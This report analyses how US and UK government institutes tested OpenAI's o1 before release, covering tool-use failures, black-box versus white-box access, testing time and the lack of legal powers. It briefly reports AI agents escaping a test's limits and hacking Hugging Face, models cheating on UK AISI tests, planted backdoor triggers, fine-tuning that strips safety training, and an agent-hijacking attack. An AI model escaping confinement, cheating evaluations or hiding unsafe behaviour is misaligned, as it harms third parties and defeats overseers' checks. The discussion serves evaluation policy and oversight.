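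Bugged Tools alone did not lower o1's results much. It was one of 14 groups in UK AISI's table of short tasks, which a human expert could complete in under an hour. If o1 had matched o1-preview's 73% on Bugged Tools, its average on the short tasks would have risen from 55% to about 59%, just below o1-preview's 60%. Its software engineering score would not have changed, because UK AISI counted Bugged Tools as general reasoning.

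The same faults may have cost o1 points elsewhere, though. If a model is capable of a task but sometimes trips over the format of a command, it should gain a lot from repeated attempts. o1's scores fit that pattern:

| Test | o1, single attempt | Best reference model, single attempt | o1, best of ten | Best reference model, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench | 48% | 49% | 81% | 78% |
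| UK short tasks | 55% | 60% | 84% | 81% |
| Bugged Tools | 24% | 73% | 64% | 97% |

On MLAgentBench and the UK short tasks, o1 was slightly behind on a single attempt and slightly ahead on the best of ten attempts (or of three, for some of the UK questions). These leads are within the margin of error, and a model with more erratic reasoning would produce the same pattern. Tool faults also can't have severely limited o1 on every test, since it led all the reference models on GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant has to answer by browsing the web.

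METR's experience suggests that the effect could still have been large. METR tested an early version of o1 for OpenAI and at first found it worse than a model already available to the public. After modest changes to the scaffold, including one that let o1 choose among six options at each step, it did better than that model and about as well as humans given two hours per task. According to OpenAI, METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, including failures to use the tools properly. METR used different tasks and perhaps a different version of the model, so the 70% figure does not apply to the institutes' tests, but METR's results show how much a score for o1 could depend on the scaffold. UK AISI had fixed only serious errors in its software agent, which it had looked for by running practice tasks on GPT-4o and the upgraded Sonnet.

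The institutes acknowledged that a version of o1 "better optimized for tool use" might have done better on many of the tests. OpenAI began offering such a version to some developers on 17 December, the day before the report came out. This newly trained o1 could call outside tools and keep to a required output format, and it scored 49% on a standard test of software repair, against 41% for o1-preview. The institutes' finding that o1 was on a par with existing models is therefore better evidence of o1's minimum abilities than of its limits.

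### What the institutes left open

The institutes made most of these points about their own work. They called the findings preliminary and said that more time and resources would have allowed clearer conclusions. They had spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so a determined user could have achieved more with them. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, similarly acknowledges that the institute's tests may underestimate what models can do.

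The testing also had gaps. UK AISI ran no automated tests of whether o1 could trick people into giving up access, or of its knowledge of critical infrastructure such as power systems. Only two of its challenges involved malicious code, only two were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state's hackers.

The institutes also did not report any tests of o1's safeguards, and the version they had lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. Missing protections matter less when measuring ability, since testers can't tell whether a model could do a task it refuses. But without safeguard tests, the report contains no evidence on how easily a member of the public could have got o1 to help with an attack. The institutes were able to test safeguards when they had the chance, since US AISI's (2024) report on the joint test of the upgraded Sonnet, a month earlier, had included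 a section on how well that model's safeguards worked.

Newer models have since far surpassed o1. According to Epoch AI's *o1*, a page that tracks the model's test scores, o1 ranks 124th of 248 models and can handle tasks that take people about 39 minutes, compared with more than 17 hours for the best model.

The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They did not say whether OpenAI should release o1, and they set no score that o1 had to stay below.

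## How deep was the testers' access, and was it enough?

US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 by sending it prompts and reading its replies. This is called black-box access because testers can't see inside the model. It was enough to establish some of what o1 could do, but not to rule out dangerous capabilities. Critics of black-box testing want outside testers to examine models' internals too. But for o1, more time and better information about the model would probably have helped the institutes more than access to its weights.

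### Why Britain dropped its request for the weights

When the British government asked for model weights in 2023, the companies considered it a nonstarter, TIME reported. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from hackers. If they gave the weights to one government, others could expect the same, including undemocratic ones.

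Officials soon decided that a chat interface would be enough for the tests they had in mind. They dropped the request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake. They also depended on the companies' goodwill and were keen not to antagonise them. UK AISI could not have done much with the weights anyway, because as late as January 2025 it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to search them for dangers.

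Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, did not think chat access was enough for every purpose. He told TIME that evaluations could not yet rule out all risks. He said some of the experiments that would give more confidence "can only be conducted at the labs", at least with the access the institute had at the time. He expected the institute to ask again, "more intensely", if it later needed the model weights.

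The companies' security argument is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to governments, since each copy gives hackers another chance to steal them, but it is a weaker reason to stop testers from examining weights that stay on a company's own computers.

### What black-box tests can miss

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers who find none that make it misbehave have not shown that it is safe. For example, someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it.

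With white-box access, meaning full access to a model's internals, testers can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to guide the search. The attacks they find this way can look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to try. Testers can also train the model further. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training and bring back abilities its developer had tried to suppress.

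Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' political views. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in conversations, while a white-box tester can also use a classifier to check whether the model's internal state reveals if the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence than many conversations without pandering, though the classifier might be too weak to pick up the signal. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

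*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit needs. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly without knowing how it works inside, and see how it would behave in practice, with less risk than deeper access would bring. Most of this is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, which doesn't claim that black-box tests are useless. Black-box testers can also get some of the benefits of white-box methods. Several of the most effective attacks on models such as GPT-4 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on closed ones.

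A company can also allow deeper access without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which testers could run any analysis on a model but not copy it. Testers could also work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could bind testers to secrecy, as they already bind financial auditors. Nobody has yet worked out how to make this kind of interface both flexible and secure, because some results could let a tester reconstruct the weights. On-site testing avoids much of that problem, but UK AISI would still have needed specialists it did not have.

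Basic documentation might have helped the testers of o1 more than any other kind of access. It is part of what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a developer built and tested a model. METR, which also tested o1, did not know which tool-use formats OpenAI had trained the model on, according to a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). METR and the institutes all struggled with o1's tool use, and a few pages of documentation might have saved the institutes some of their limited time.

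### Tests the companies agreed not to watch

A tester who uses a model on a company's computers has to worry that the company is watching. Some researchers feared that employees who saw the British tests could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

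TIME reported that the two sides compromised. The companies would keep no logs of UK AISI's tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information, and they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Irving argued that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with the harmless virus "can do the same thing for the dangerous virus".

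Irving's argument is convincing for general laboratory skills, which carry over from one virus to another, but less so where the danger lies in specific facts about a particular virus. OpenAI said it had removed sensitive material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from o1's training data, so o1 could in principle have been more helpful with the harmless virus than with the dangerous one. The method also can't show how well a model's safeguards work, because harmless questions shouldn't trigger them.

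The promise about logs was hard to check because the tests ran on the companies' own machines. It may also have made testing harder, because engineers need to see a test to point out that the tester's software is mishandling their model, which was a problem with o1.

### Did they test the right model, for long enough?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had a different complaint. He noticed that o1 often did worse than o1-preview in OpenAI's system card, although users found o1 better. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was finished. This copy was worse at following instructions. Testing it instead of the finished model would also help explain why o1 trailed o1-preview in OpenAI's own hacking tests.

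Roon argued in defence that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off its abilities. But a low score from a weaker copy is weak evidence about whether the stronger, released model is dangerous. As Mowshowitz pointed out, judging whether a model is safe requires an upper bound on what it can do, and OpenAI described its results as a lower bound. OpenAI had warned in the card that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly", a much milder caution than Roon's explanation called for. Mowshowitz sent the company a draft and got no substantive reply in the two days before he published.

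He hoped the two institutes had tested the final o1, but their report leaves this unclear. US AISI and UK AISI list the model as a version of o1 "released on Dec 5, 2024", but elsewhere they call it an early, pre-deployment version and warn that an updated one might give different results. They most likely tested a model close to the released one but not identical to it. This weakens the argument that black-box tests show how a system will behave in practice, because that is only true if testers have the system people will use.

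The early version of o1 lacked some safeguards, but this did not harm the tests of its abilities, which would ideally use a version with no safeguards at all. To find out how well the safeguards work, testers need the version that the public will get. The institutes' copy was not ideal for either kind of test. It may still have refused some tasks, and testers could not use it to learn how well the finished safeguards would hold up.

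The institutes described their access to o1 only as "limited" and did not say how many days they had. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, as Chivers (2025) relates in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one tester called this reckless.

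TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reported that the newspaper had spoken to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. One criticism, which Mowshowitz also made, was that OpenAI had tested less advanced versions than the ones it released. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that the company had struck a "good balance". Automated tests can run quickly, so cutting the time by nine tenths need not make the testing ten times worse. But people still have to read the results and work out why a model failed, as the institutes had to do with o1.

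It isn't clear whether the Financial Times' sources included government testers. But if the institutes had as little time as the people the newspaper interviewed, deeper access would have helped them little, because studying a model's internals takes longer than asking it questions.

### Results without consequences

OpenAI mentioned the institutes in one sentence of its system card, which stated that they had tested "a version of the o1 model" and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". OpenAI already had the institutes' initial findings. It was not excluding external results as a rule, because the card included findings from METR and from Apollo Research, another outside tester.

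OpenAI did not explain the omission. The reason may have been innocent, since the findings were preliminary and the institutes soon published their own report. But on release day, users could learn only that two governments had tested o1, which sounds reassuring whatever the tests found. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can create such unearned trust.

UK AISI has not been very open either. It often does not disclose its results or whether a company has acted on them, citing security and intellectual property, TIME reported. In 2024 a House of Commons committee asked UK AISI to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had requested changes, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Knowing whether it requested changes matters most for judging whether the tests made any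 model safer.

Neither institute could block a release, and both relied on companies to volunteer their next models, which gave them a reason to avoid offending a company like OpenAI. Irving told TIME that UK AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". There is no clear evidence that either institute softened a finding. In their joint test of an Anthropic model a month before o1's release, they reported that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Still, a legal right to access would have given them more freedom to criticise.

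### Could a British law help?

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, Britain still had no such law. In a June 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords said the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called the government's approach to AI chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The criticism was about AI policy in general, but it also applies to testing, which still depended on companies granting access voluntarily.

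The pressure increased after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was that developers' own pre-deployment tests were robust enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

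The government's October plans were more specific, but they concerned incident reporting rather than access to models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but this was only an appeal, without a power to stop them.

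In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They included the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

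A legal right of access would make UK AISI less dependent on goodwill, but it might be hard to enforce against OpenAI. The committee acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but OpenAI could then launch elsewhere first, and British testers would get the model no sooner.

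A British law would not bind the White House either. In September, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from UK AISI, and access did not resume for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into other work, such as helping to build up a British industry of private AI testers. That might make the institute more resilient, but private testers would also need companies to give them access.

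### Deeper access, fewer public results

OpenAI gave government testers more access after o1. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it got the kind of outside-the-box information that METR had partly lacked. CAISI also attacked the released version, so it was clearly testing the right model.

OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws. By combining them with a method for hijacking the agent, an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a much clearer case than the o1 exercise of testing making a product safer. But the product was already on sale, so the example supports testing after release at least as much as testing before it.

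UK AISI spent part of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says it gave the institute versions of its models with some protections removed, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. This kind of access lets testers measure what a model can do separately from how well the protections stop people from using those abilities, which the halfway version of o1 did not allow.

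By May 2026 developers were often giving CAISI such models too. CAISI's newest agreements with developers other than OpenAI allow testing in classified settings, where testers may not need harmless stand-ins. OpenAI's updated memorandum may contain similar terms, but neither side has published it.

The public has gained less from these changes. The institutes do not appear to have published a joint report as detailed as the one on o1 for any later OpenAI model. NIST's recent published evaluations mostly cover Chinese models. One likely reason is that many Chinese developers release their weights, so CAISI can test those models without permission and doesn't risk losing future access by criticising them. UK AISI has released some results for OpenAI's newer models, including hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are useful, but they give outsiders a narrower range of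 evidence than they had for o1 and less opportunity to check the testers' work.

Wider access alone does not make the scores reliable, either. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in its tests, and a model that cheats can pass without having the ability the testers wanted to measure.
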